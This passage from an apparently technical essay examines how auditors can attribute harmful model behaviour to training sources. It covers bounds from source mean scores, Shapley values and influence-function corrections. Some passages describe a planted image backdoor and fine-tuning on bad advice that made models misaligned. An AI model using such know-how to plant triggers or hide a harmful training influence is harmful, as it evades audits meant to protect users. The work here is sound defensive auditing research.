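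Few companies had published even this much by 12 January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five summaries by then, none from a major provider. On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, and three weeks later it sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California has required a "high-level summary" since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures there vague. OpenAI's, for example, names broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data.

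Some outsiders now work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. One of the four is Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. That review does not cover training data, but a company might plausibly give an assessor with this kind of access a table of source scores while withholding private or commercially sensitive documents.

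Outsiders could also try to compute scores themselves. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on the target model's data and used them to score documents. They then checked how well sums of these scores ranked the outputs of target models retrained on random subsets of the data. For a GPT-2 target, the rank correlation was 0.17 with a substitute of the same design and size, and 0.16 with one that had two-thirds of the parameters. For an image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.32 with an identical design to 0.05 with a much simpler one. An outsider who knows the model's general design therefore loses little accuracy by not having the model itself, though even 0.17 is a weak correlation.

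These experiments assume that the outsider has the entire training set. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption partly by pointing to disclosure laws such as the AI Act, but the Act's summaries contain domain names, not documents. Still, the outsider can visit a listed website if it is public and estimate what share of its pages a classifier would flag. If the company also supplies the site's mean influence score, the outsider knows both x and y.

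### Bounds for a single source

The bounds below are a new application of Duncan and Davis's method to influence scores, not a result from a published audit.

Take a source of 10,000 forum posts with a mean score of 0.2. Every post's score lies between −1 and 1, and a classifier has flagged 1,000 posts, or 10%. Let F be the mean score of the flagged posts and R the mean score of the rest. The source's mean is the average over all its posts, so

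0.2 = 0.1F + 0.9R

If every flagged post scores 1, the flagged posts contribute 0.1 to the source's mean, and the rest must average 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. If every flagged post scores −1, the rest must average 0.3/0.9 = 0.333. The mean of the unflagged posts therefore lies in [0.111, 0.333]. The mean of the flagged posts can still be anything in [−1, 1], so the source's score doesn't narrow its range.

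For a source with mean m, a flagged share x and scores between l and h, the bounds are

max(l, (m − (1 − x)h)/x) ≤ F ≤ min(h, (m − (1 − x)l)/x)

max(l, (m − xh)/(1 − x)) ≤ R ≤ min(h, (m − xl)/(1 − x))

If 10% of a source's posts are flagged and scores range from −1 to 1, the source's mean score rules out some values for the flagged posts' mean only when it is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Few sources are likely to be that extreme. As in a precinct where nearly all voters belong to one group, the overall average constrains the majority's average but usually not the minority's, and here the minority is the flagged posts, which interest the auditor most.

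The forum's scores sum to 2,000, of which the flagged posts account for somewhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Deleting them would remove at most half of the total, and could raise it to as much as 3,000 if the flagged posts were pushing the model away from the harmful output. The auditor can tell the developers that deleting the flagged posts would not bring the forum's total to zero, but not whether it would help. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups of data can hide opposing effects, which may be happening here.

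All of this depends on scores being limited to between −1 and 1. Gradient similarity has those limits if the auditor measures it as a cosine. But a cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so bounds on the mean cosine don't show how strongly the posts changed the model. Influence functions have no such limits. If scores could run from −10 to 10, the unflagged mean could lie anywhere between −0.889 and 1.333, and the auditor would not know the sign of either group's mean. For this forum, the sign of the unflagged mean becomes uncertain once scores can reach 2, because the flagged posts could then account for the entire total.

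The source's mean also sets a minimum on how many posts are harmful, meaning that they score above zero. Those posts score at most 1 and the others at most 0, so the mean can't exceed the harmful share. With a mean of 0.2, at least 20% of the posts must therefore be harmful. Exactly 2,000 posts might score 1 while the other 8,000 score 0, or all 10,000 might score 0.2. Developers could fix the forum with a good filter in the first case, but in the second no posts would stand out to be removed. If scores had no upper limit, a single post with a score of 2,000 could account for the whole total, so only one post would have to be above zero.

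The auditor also has to measure the flagged share, x, in the same units as the mean. If 0.2 is the mean score per token, x is the share of tokens in flagged posts. If the 1,000 flagged posts are short and make up only 1% of the forum's tokens, the unflagged mean is between 0.192 and 0.212. If they are long and make up half of the tokens, the flagged and unflagged means could each be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.

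Outside auditors may also not know the size of a source, which they need to convert its total score into a mean. The EU's summaries give the size of training data only within broad ranges. If the forum's total score is 2,000 and an auditor knows only that it has between 5,000 and 20,000 posts, its mean score lies between 0.1 and 0.4. With 10% of the posts flagged, the mean for the unflagged posts could then be anything from 0 to 0.556.

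The bounds are for an auditor who can't see the posts or can't run the model. An auditor who can score even a modest random sample should do that instead. If scores lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, guarantees that the mean of a random sample of 738 flagged posts is within 0.1 of the true mean at least 95% of the time, however unevenly the scores are distributed.

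### An experiment with shared scores

The same limit appeared in an experiment in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), where the cause of a behaviour was known in advance. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded responses more likely. After a short warm-up on worked examples, the model earned a bonus for answering one nonsense word with another, "QZXBT". Only some responses in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps were eligible for the bonus, and the ones that earned it were the known cause. In an earlier, closely matched version, retraining without the rewarded responses weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

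Nautiyal then ran several attribution methods that gave all the responses in a training step the same score, much as a source score treats all of a source's documents alike. About 40% of the responses they selected had earned the bonus, more than four times the rate expected by chance. But nearly all of this success came from distinguishing steps in which the model was learning from steps in which it was not. Among the early steps with any learning, every method's success rate was within three percentage points of chance.

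As Nautiyal acknowledges, this failure follows from the design, because responses with identical scores can't be ranked against one another. More troublingly, ranking steps by gradient size alone worked about as well as the methods that targeted the behaviour. A source could similarly receive a high score because the model learned a lot from it, rather than because it taught the harm. Scoring each response separately did not reliably fix the problem. After Nautiyal corrected for the responses' fluency, one gradient method could separate those containing the nonsense word from the others in two of three runs. When Nautiyal generated new responses from one of the two successful models, the method no longer clearly beat chance.

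### Assuming that flagged documents are worse

The auditor might assume that the forum's flagged posts score at least as high, on average, as its other posts. The flagged mean would then be at least 0.2 and the unflagged mean at most 0.2, because the forum's overall mean of 0.2 lies between them. With the earlier bounds, the flagged mean would be in [0.2, 1] and the unflagged mean in [0.111, 0.2]. Elzayn and colleagues use the same reasoning for a single neighbourhood and credit it to the economist Charles Manski.

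Under this assumption, deleting the flagged posts would remove between 200 and 1,000 of the forum's total of 2,000, so the deletion could no longer backfire. The auditor still wouldn't know whether it would remove a tenth of the total or half.

Whether the assumption is plausible depends on the classifier. A classifier that detects insults will also flag posts in which moderators quote insults to object to them, and those posts might train a model to express disapproval of abuse. Matlin and colleagues note that text that filters would discard can supply useful structure, and that influential text can teach a model a shortcut. They also treat any readable label for high-scoring data as only a hypothesis, because shared wording or the identity of the source could produce the same scores. An outsider could test the assumption on a similar forum whose posts are public, using a model with a similar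 design. The test would only need to show which group scores higher, but the auditor would still have to assume that the two forums are alike in this respect.

### Regression across sources

An auditor with scores for many sources could plot each source's mean score against its flagged share and fit a line. This is Goodman's regression, with documents in place of voters. Suppose that forums with 10%, 30% and 50% of their posts flagged have mean scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The fitted line is y = 0.15 + 0.5x, so the estimated mean score is 0.65 for flagged posts (x = 1) and 0.15 for the rest (x = 0).

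As with voters, a contextual effect could bias these estimates without changing the line. A forum with careless moderators may have both more flagged posts and worse unflagged ones. The same line would appear if flagged and unflagged posts both averaged 0.15 + 0.5x, or if flagged posts averaged −0.05 + 0.7x and unflagged posts averaged 0.15 + 0.7x. In the forum with 10% flagged, flagged posts would average 0.65 under the regression's assumption, 0.2 under the first alternative and 0.02 under the second. Deleting them would lower the forum's mean from 0.2 to 0.15 under the regression's assumption, leave it unchanged under the first alternative and raise it to 0.22 under the second.

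Goodman's assumption is at least as hard to satisfy for training data as for voters. It would require flagged posts on a closely moderated medical forum to have the same average score as flagged posts on an extremist forum. Comparing only similar sources would make the assumption more believable, but a corpus divided into 8 or 24 sources allows few such comparisons.

Flagged text may also be rare in every source. Elzayn and colleagues show that the regression tends to give extreme estimates when groups barely differ in their make-up, because it magnifies any other difference between them. If two sources have flagged shares of 1% and 2% and mean scores of 0.20 and 0.22, the fitted line implies a mean score of 2.18 for flagged documents, even though no document can score above 1.

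Adding more sources would make the fitted line more precise, but it would not reveal the mean for flagged documents in any one source. McCartan and Kuriwaki point out that each group contributes only one observation, so no estimator of a single group's internal averages is guaranteed to approach the true values as the number of groups grows. An auditor deciding what to delete from one forum needs the averages for that forum rather than averages over all forums.

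The line can still be useful under a weaker assumption, that flagged posts score on average at least as high in forums where more posts are flagged, and that the same holds for unflagged posts. The slope is then at least as large as the gap between the mean scores of flagged and unflagged posts in the same forum, as Elzayn and colleagues prove for neighbourhoods. In the forum with 10% flagged, the gap is at most 0.5, so the flagged mean is at most 0.65 and the unflagged mean is at least 0.15. If flagged posts also score on average at least as high as the rest, the flagged mean lies in [0.2, 0.65] and the unflagged mean in [0.15, 0.2]. The simplest version of the proof requires any two sources with the same flagged share to have the same flagged mean and the same unflagged mean. That might be roughly true of similar forums, but it is unlikely to be true of a forum and an encyclopedia.

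### Where the analogy with voters fails

The accounting identity holds for a source's mean influence score because each document in the source has a score, even if no one has computed it, just as each voter has a vote.

A leave-group-out effect is a single change in the behaviour of the whole model rather than an average over documents, so the documents have no separate outcomes. The causal framework of Frauen and colleagues likewise defines outcomes for training runs, not for individual documents.

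Developers could measure each document's effect by retraining without that document alone. These effects need not add up to the effect of removing the whole source, because documents can interact. Heo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which adding up individual scores gave inaccurate estimates of group effects.

Without the accounting identity, the bounds no longer hold even for the unflagged majority. Suppose that removing the whole forum cuts a model's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 4%. Deleting only the flagged posts might achieve the entire 6-point reduction, or none of it if the model learns the same behaviour from the other posts. An auditor could restore the bounds by assuming that the documents' effects are additive, but would need evidence for that assumption and for any limits on the size of a single document's effect.

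A milder problem affects the mean score, because a document's influence depends on the rest of the training data. The range of 1,000 to 3,000 for the forum's total after deletion uses scores from the model the auditor examined, but the remaining posts would have different scores if the model were retrained without the deleted ones.

Other source scores are even harder to connect to documents. *Traceprop* adds up absolute values when it scores a source, so positive and negative influences can't cancel. If half of a source's examples score 0.5 and half score −0.5, it gets the same sum as a source of the same size whose examples all score 0.5. The method passed a preset test of accuracy on three of four real datasets, mostly financial records. The exception was a single table that researchers had divided into "sources" after the fact. Passing is evidence that the method can identify an influential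 source, but the score doesn't show whether the influence of that source's documents was positive or negative.

If document effects are additive, the bounds apply to an uncentred mixture coefficient after rescaling, but not to a centred one, because centring removes the zero point. For example, if the average source had a mean score of 0.3, the forum's centred coefficient would be negative, even though at least 20% of its posts must push the model towards the harm.

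### What each kind of score supports

Matlin and colleagues list what different kinds of evidence about training data do not establish. One entry, which applies to retraining, is that a successful data change does not show that the reason for making it was right. If removing the forum makes a model less abusive, the flagged insults still may not have caused the abuse.

The table shows how the same caution applies to each kind of source score, assuming the score is positive and the flagged documents are a small minority.

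| Evidence about the source | Supported | Supported under a named assumption | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean document score, with known limits on scores | A range for the unflagged mean; a minimum share of documents that score above zero | If flagged documents score at least as high as the rest: the flagged mean is no lower than the source's mean | Which documents are harmful; whether flagged documents are worse than the rest |
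| Mean document score, without limits | At least one document scores above zero | If flagged documents score at least as high as the rest: the flagged mean is no lower than the source's mean | How many documents score above zero; the sign of the unflagged mean |
| Regression of mean scores on flagged shares | Whether sources with more flagged text have higher mean scores | If the mean scores of flagged and unflagged documents are unrelated to the flagged share and to source size: the average gap between them | Whether flagged documents are worse than others in the same source |
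| Leave-group-out effect | How the behaviour changed when developers removed the source in those training runs | If document effects add up and have known limits: the same bounds as for a mean score | How much of the change would come from deleting only the flagged documents |
| Centred mixture coefficient | How more of this source, in place of the others, changed the behaviour across the tested blends | If document effects add up: whether its mean document score is above that of the average source | Whether its documents push the model towards the harm at all |
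| Training on the source alone | Whether the source can produce the behaviour without the others | If document effects add up: the source's mean document score | Whether removing the source would end the behaviour; which of its documents are responsible |

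## Do the effects of documents add up to the effect of their group?

Several conclusions in the table above hold only if the effects of documents add up. They may not, because a model can learn the same thing from either of two sources, or may need both to learn it.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about drug doses, and would give none if developers removed both source A and source B from its training data. If A and B contain the same bad advice, they may be redundant, so that either one is enough to produce the full 10%. Removing only A would then change nothing, because the model would still learn the advice from B. The sources could instead be complementary. If A lists doses for drugs only by their street names, and B explains those names, the model might need both sources to give any harmful answers, so removing either one would reduce the rate to zero.

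A leave-one-out score is the leave-group-out score of a single source or document. The table gives scores for both cases and for a third, in which each source adds 5 points whether or not the other is present. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Either source is enough | The model needs both | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with only one of the two sources | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out score of each source | 0 | 10 | 5 |
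| Sum of the leave-one-out scores | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Effect of removing both sources | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each source | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value in the last row comes from game theory, and *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data. A source's Shapley value is the average change in behaviour when that source is added to the training set, across every possible order of adding the sources one at a time. If either source alone is enough, A adds 10 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If both are necessary, the reverse happens. A's Shapley value is 5 points in both cases.

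*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists the rules that define the Shapley value. One rule makes the scores add up to the total effect, and another gives equal scores to sources that are interchangeable. Two interchangeable sources with a joint effect of 10 points must therefore get 5 each, however they interact.

Equal shares may be a sensible way to divide credit. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of two copyright owners with nearly identical data, who would both have leave-one-out scores close to zero. But *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that, under the Shapley value, someone who merely duplicated a dataset could claim half of its value. A developer deciding what to delete has a more basic problem, because deleting a source with a Shapley value of 5 might reduce the harm by 0, 5 or 10 points.

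With two sources, a source's Shapley value is the average of the harm it causes alone and its leave-one-out score. An auditor learns more by reporting these two numbers separately. If the source causes more harm alone than removing it prevents, the sources are redundant, and if it causes less, they are complementary. The bad career advice described earlier looks redundant, since training on a small random sample of it misaligned the model but removing a larger sample had little effect.

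### When many documents teach the same thing

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, calculate the scores for larger sets of interchangeable examples, assuming that any one example has the same effect on the model as its whole set. If removing a whole set of m ≥ 2 examples would change the behaviour by ρ, each example has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of ρ/m.

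Suppose that 1,000 near-copies of a post cause 10 points of harm, and that any one copy is enough to cause all of it. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 0.01. These values correctly add up to 10 for the whole set, but they also add up to 9.99 for any 999 copies, even though deleting those 999 would not reduce the harm. Ranking documents by Shapley value would also be misleading. An unrelated document that causes half a point of harm would rank above every copy, although deleting all the copies would remove 20 times as much harm.

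An auditor might try to avoid this by deleting the highest-scoring item, retraining, scoring the rest again and repeating. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, this procedure finds the most influential pair of examples in a linear regression in cases where a single ranking fails because effects cancel. But the procedure doesn't solve the problem of redundant sources. Suppose that A and B can each cause the same 10 points of harm and that a third source, C, adds 1 point of its own. C has the highest leave-one-out score, so the auditor deletes it first. Deleting either A or B next removes no further harm, so the two deletions remove 1 point in total, while deleting A and B would have removed 10. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) calls such cases "greedy failure", which can arise when the best pair of deletions doesn't include the best single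 deletion.

### Why influence scores add up

Influence functions can't reveal these interactions because they score a group as the sum of its documents' scores. The formula multiplies every document's gradient by the same two quantities, which the auditor computes once from the finished model, so multiplying the summed gradients gives the same result as multiplying each one separately and adding the results. As Koh and colleagues explain, this amounts to removing a tiny amount of weight from every document in the group and extrapolating in a straight line to removing all of it. Each document's score is therefore calculated as if the others were still in the training data.

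A linear approximation is usually accurate enough to estimate the effect of removing a single document. Basu, You and Feizi (2020) show in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the next term in the approximation grows with the square of the share of data removed. The square is a trillionth for one document in a million. For a source that makes up a tenth of the corpus, it is a hundredth, which may be too large to ignore.

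The calculation contains two linear approximations. The first estimates how removing the group shifts the parameters, and Basu and colleagues improve this step. The second, which Heo and colleagues improve, estimates how that shift changes the behaviour.

### A correction for pairs of documents

Let f be the model's loss on a harmful output, which rises when developers remove documents that teach that output. Let u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i, θ) for document i. Deleting that document from a training set of N documents shifts the parameters by about u_i/N. For a group S, the shift is about u_S/N, where u_S is the sum of the members' u_i. The estimate by Heo and colleagues is

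f(model without S) − f(full model) ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first term multiplies the parameter shift by the slope of f, which gives the sum of the influence scores divided by N. The second term accounts for the change in that slope as the parameters move, using H_f, the matrix of second derivatives of f.

Writing out u_S as a sum turns the second term into a sum over pairs of documents, in which each pair contributes

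κ(i, j) = u_iᵀ H_f u_j

If f curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive for two documents whose removal would shift the parameters in similar ways, near zero for unrelated documents, and negative for documents whose removal would shift the parameters in opposing ways. In a neural network, f can curve downwards in some directions, and similar shifts along those directions lower κ. The sum also pairs each document with itself, but those terms only refine the document's own score, so the interaction comes from the pairs of different documents.

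Heo and colleagues show that, for a simple classifier with two classes, the sign of κ for two similar examples depends on whether they have the same label. Examples with the same label are redundant, while examples with different labels are complementary because the classifier learns from the pair where to draw the boundary.

The correction is easiest to follow for k identical documents. Every pair then has the same κ, so the estimated effect of removing all of them is

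a·k + ½·b·k²

where a is the influence score of one document divided by N, and b is κ/N². Let a = 0.01, b = 0.0004 and k = 100. The sum of the influence scores is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The correction is ½ × 0.0004 × 10,000 = 2, so the corrected estimate is 3. If f is the negative natural logarithm of the harmful output's probability, a rise of 1 would make that output about 2.7 times less likely, and a rise of 3 would make it about 20 times less likely.

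Almost all of the correction comes from interactions between documents. A document removed alone would have a corrected effect of 0.0102, and 100 such effects add up to 1.02. The other 1.98 of the group's corrected effect comes from pairs of different documents. For a group of 10 documents, the scores would sum to 0.10 and the corrected estimate would be 0.12, so an auditor who tested the scores on small groups might find little wrong with them.

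### Removing documents and adding them

When developers add a group instead of removing it, only the first term changes sign. Adding 10 more copies of the document changes f by −0.10 + 0.02 = −0.08. The sum of the scores gives an effect of size 0.10 in both cases, so it understates the effect of removing 10 copies (0.12) and overstates the effect of adding 10 (0.08).

Because of diminishing returns, removing copies of a document raises the loss on the harmful output by more than a linear estimate, and adding copies lowers it by less. The first copies in the training set lower the loss steeply and later ones lower it less, so the curve of loss against number of copies gradually flattens. The linear estimate is a straight line that touches this curve at the current number of copies. The curve lies above that line on both sides, so the actual loss is higher than the estimate whether copies are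 removed or added.

The corrected formula also has limits. For 100 added copies it gives −1 + 2 = +1, which would mean that adding harmful text makes the harmful output less likely. The formula describes a parabola that is lowest at 25 added copies and then rises, while the real curve would presumably flatten out. The estimate of 3 for removing 100 copies comes from the same parabola, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it without retraining.

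The sum can also overstate the effect of removal. An auditor might choose f to be the loss on a safe answer instead of a harmful one. Removing harmful documents would then lower f, making a negative. With a = −0.01 and the same b, the sum for 10 documents is −0.10, but removing them changes f by −0.10 + 0.02 = −0.08. For the same documents, the sum could therefore understate how much less likely the harmful answer becomes and overstate how much more likely the safe answer becomes. Koh and colleagues saw both patterns in their experiments. Summed scores usually understated the effect of removal, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Whether the sum could serve as an approximate lower bound, as they suggested, therefore depends on what the auditor measures.

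### Ranking groups

Summing the scores of individual examples can rank groups accurately even when it gets the size of their effects wrong. Koh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five datasets for tasks such as filtering spam and predicting hospital readmissions. They built 1,700 groups from each dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. To make the test hard, they often grouped examples with similar features or gradients. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even where the scores were far from the true effects in size.

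They also tested naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, each worker's examples formed one group, much like a source in a language model's corpus. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. Workers whose examples improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. An auditor who ranks sources by their effect on one kind of harmful output therefore can't assume that the ranking holds for another kind.

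These high correlations aren't guaranteed even for linear models. For a common family of linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues consider removing k identical examples and derive a better estimate of the change in a prediction:

sum of influence scores / (1 − k·c)

Here c is the share of the training loss's curvature, in the direction that matters for this example, that comes from a single copy. If many similar examples remain after the removal, k·c is small and the sum is nearly right. If few remain, k·c is close to 1 and the true effect is much larger than the sum. Suppose one group has a summed score of 2 and k·c = 0.1, while another has a summed score of 1 and k·c = 0.8. The better estimates are 2.2 and 5, so the ranking reverses. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which such differences eliminated the correlation between summed and true effects, and others in which the sum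 had the wrong sign. Stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, limits how much k·c can vary and makes the ranking more reliable.

Results for neural networks are less consistent. Basu and colleagues tried the sum and their own correction on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Neither correlated significantly with the effects of retraining, whether they chose the groups at random or from a single class. Their correction had worked much better for logistic regression on the same digits, where it raised the correlation by at least 15% for groups from a single class, and almost always by more than 40% for random groups that held over 36% of the data.

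Heo and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and model, including several neural networks. In most cases, they built 50 groups of 400 similar examples and retrained the model from scratch without each group. The sum ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but its correlation with the true ranking was close to zero in the hardest cases. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Also adding the correction by Basu and colleagues made little difference in some cases and substantially worsened the ranking in others.

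Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers built their groups. Koh and colleagues' largest groups were 100 times the size of their smallest, and larger groups often have larger effects, which makes groups of such different sizes easier to rank. Heo and colleagues compared groups of equal size within each dataset, and they picked similar examples because additive scores handle them badly. A language model's sources vary widely in size, like Koh and colleagues' groups, but contain similar documents, like Heo and colleagues' groups. An auditor should therefore be more confident in a ranking that puts a huge source above a tiny one than in a ranking of several sources of similar size, especially if those sources contain many near-duplicates.

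### Estimating the size of an effect

A ranking can tell developers which source to investigate first, but they also need the size of the effect to know whether removing that source would bring the harm below an acceptable level. The evidence for summed scores is weaker for effect size than for ranking. When Basu and colleagues removed 60% of the training examples from a logistic regression on artificial data, the sum was far from the true effect, while their corrected estimate was fairly close. They did not have similar success with a neural network.

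In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well the sum of individual effects ranks groups and how well it predicts the size of each group's effect. They removed random groups from the training data of a logistic regression and two neural networks, and found that the sum ranked the groups accurately without correction. They measured the accuracy of the predicted sizes with R², which equals 1 when every estimate is exactly right. Multiplying the sum by a single correction factor improved R² for all three models. Splitting each group into two clusters, each with its own factor, improved it further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the larger network.

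These figures are probably optimistic for an audit. Choi and colleagues adjusted each model while keeping it close to its original state instead of retraining it in full, and influence functions predict the effects of such adjustments more accurately. The effects of random groups are also easier to predict than those of sources full of similar documents.

In their experiments, the error of the sum tended to be larger when scores varied more within a group. An auditor therefore has more reason to doubt the total for a source whose documents have strong opposing effects.

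Heo and colleagues report only rank correlations, so their experiments can't show whether their correction gets the sizes of effects right. The true effect of the 100 identical documents could be 1, 3 or 10 without changing the rank correlation, as long as the groups stayed in the same order.

### Choosing data for large models

Retraining a large language model many times takes too much compute for most researchers, so the evidence at larger scales comes from data selection experiments, in which researchers use the scores to choose documents, train a model on them and measure its performance. These experiments measure useful skills rather than harm. They also test the effect of adding data, and additive scores overstate the benefit of adding similar documents.

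For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest influence scores gave an average result of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from choosing at random. On school mathematics problems, the score was 19.35, against 46.75 for random examples. Choosing examples one at a time, and using the interaction term to penalise those similar to earlier choices, raised the average to 66.85. Both influence methods used the same gradients, so the difference between them is good evidence that redundancy caused the poor result. The extra calculation took 0.07 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 31 for the preparation that both methods shared.

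Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, applied a similar idea to pretraining, with a method called Group-MATES. They briefly trained a partly finished language model on pairs of documents and recorded how its loss on a reference task changed. A second, smaller model then learned to predict the effect of a pair. Before training adjusts its weights, its formula is

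effect of the pair = s₁ + (1 − similarity) × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the predicted effects of the separate documents. If the documents are identical in the smaller model's representation, their similarity is 1 and the second adds nothing. If they are unrelated, their similarity is 0 and the effects add up. A negative similarity means that the second document adds more than it would alone. In one such pair, the first document solved an equation using the greatest common divisor and the second defined that term.

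Selections based on separate scores began to differ from those based on group effects after only about a hundred documents. For a model with 412 million parameters, the average score over 22 tasks was 0.214 with random selection and 0.235 with Group-MATES. Without the similarity term the score was 0.227, so the interactions accounted for roughly a third of the improvement. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the gain over random selection was 4% instead of 10%. The later, published version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), reports reaching the same performance with up to 1.75 times fewer tokens.

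Group-MATES was better at recognising redundant documents than strongly complementary ones. That would matter in an audit, because similar wording can help an auditor find redundant documents, but complementary documents, such as a list of doses and a glossary of street names, may have little wording in common.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ran a selection experiment and another closer to an audit. In the selection experiment, they trained an image classifier on 1% of a set of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 23.2% with the images that had the highest influence scores, 30.8% with random images and 35.3% with images chosen by a method that scores whole sets. Much of the problem with the influence scores was that they favoured some classes of image over others. Requiring equal numbers from each class helped considerably,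 but the set-based method still did better.

In the other experiment, Tailor and colleagues planted a backdoor, a small pattern in the corner of an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Each class had 50 altered training images, and the task was to find the 50 responsible for a given error. The top 50 images by influence score included only about 6% of them. Another method, which scores a set of images by how much more uncertain the classifier would become without it, found all 50. But redundancy may not fully explain why influence scores failed, because looking for images with similar internal representations found 98.5%, even though that method scores each image separately. The method that found all 50 also did much worse than the best set-based method at choosing images to train on, so a score that works well for selecting data may not be the right one for deciding what to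 remove.

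## Do all documents in a harmful source contribute equally?

Suppose source A holds 1,000 documents that each have an influence score of 0, while source B holds 500 documents at +0.4 and 500 at −0.4. Both sources have a mean and a sum of 0, so an auditor who scores whole sources would treat them alike. Deleting documents from A would not change the corpus's total score, but deleting the positive half of B would lower it by 200, and deleting the negative half by mistake would raise it by 200.

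How badly source scores mislead depends on where the variation in document scores lies. Let source k hold a share p_k of all documents, with a mean score of m_k and a variance of v_k among its own documents, and let m be the mean for the whole corpus. The variance of all the document scores is then

total variance = Σ p_k(m_k − m)² + Σ p_k·v_k

The left-hand sum is the variance between sources, and the right-hand sum is the variance within them. The between-source share is the variance between sources divided by the total. It is 1 if all documents within each source have the same score, and 0 if all sources have the same mean score, as A and B do.

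When the between-source share of the variance in scores is low, a document's source is a poor predictor of its score. Suppose half of the 1,000 documents in source C score 0.6 and half score −0.2, while half of the 1,000 in source D score 0.4 and half score −0.4. The mean is 0.2 for C and 0 for D. The variance is 0.01 between sources and 0.16 within them, so the between-source share is about 6%. Deleting all of C, the worse source, would reduce the total score by 200. Deleting the 1,000 highest-scoring documents would reduce it by 500, and half of those documents would come from D.

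Random error in the scores also lowers the share, because it adds to the spread within sources but mostly averages out in their means. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from training runs of the same model with different random seeds. If each run's scores consist of a stable part and independent noise, a correlation of 0.8 implies that noise makes up roughly a fifth of the variance. Correcting for that would raise a share of 6% only to about 7%. The amount of noise depends on the method. Relative to their size, scores from *f-INE* (2025), a method designed to allow for randomness in training, varied 64% less across three seeds than scores from LESS, an established gradient method. But comparing seeds can't detect an error that a method repeats in every run, so the auditor still needs to retrain the model to find out whether the differences between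 documents are real.

### A dataset in which every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues ran that test on the bad career advice described earlier and on two similar datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars and education. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning on the bad advice. They evaluated models with 44 general questions and counted an answer as misaligned if another model rated it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

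They ranked the examples by EK-FAC score, deleted a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each condition. For comparison, they also retrained models after deleting the same amount of data at random. The table gives approximate results for career advice, including those for deletions based on WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses.

| Fifth of the career advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
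|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random examples | Almost unchanged |
| Highest influence scores | 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Paulo and colleagues sorted the career advice by influence and trained models on one tenth at a time. Misalignment generally fell from the highest-scoring tenth to the lowest, though not at every step. Training on the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it.

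Even low-scoring examples were harmful when used alone. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the best-chosen 5%. That is worse than training on no bad advice, but deleting low-scoring examples from the full set also made the model worse, probably because they dilute the effect of the other bad advice. Shorter training doesn't explain this result, because the researchers found almost the same differences when they repeated the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

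Part of the effect may come from how well the model learns the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the dataset gave bad advice in the original domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset. Some of the low-scoring examples are barely bad. One tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends. A high-scoring example tells a paralegal interested in programming to learn only outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting.

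Ranking the documents helps a developer less here than the size of these differences might suggest. A model trained without the worst fifth still gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, while dropping the whole dataset would avoid the problem. Variation within a source justifies selecting individual documents only if some of the source is worth keeping.

### Harmful content and causal contribution

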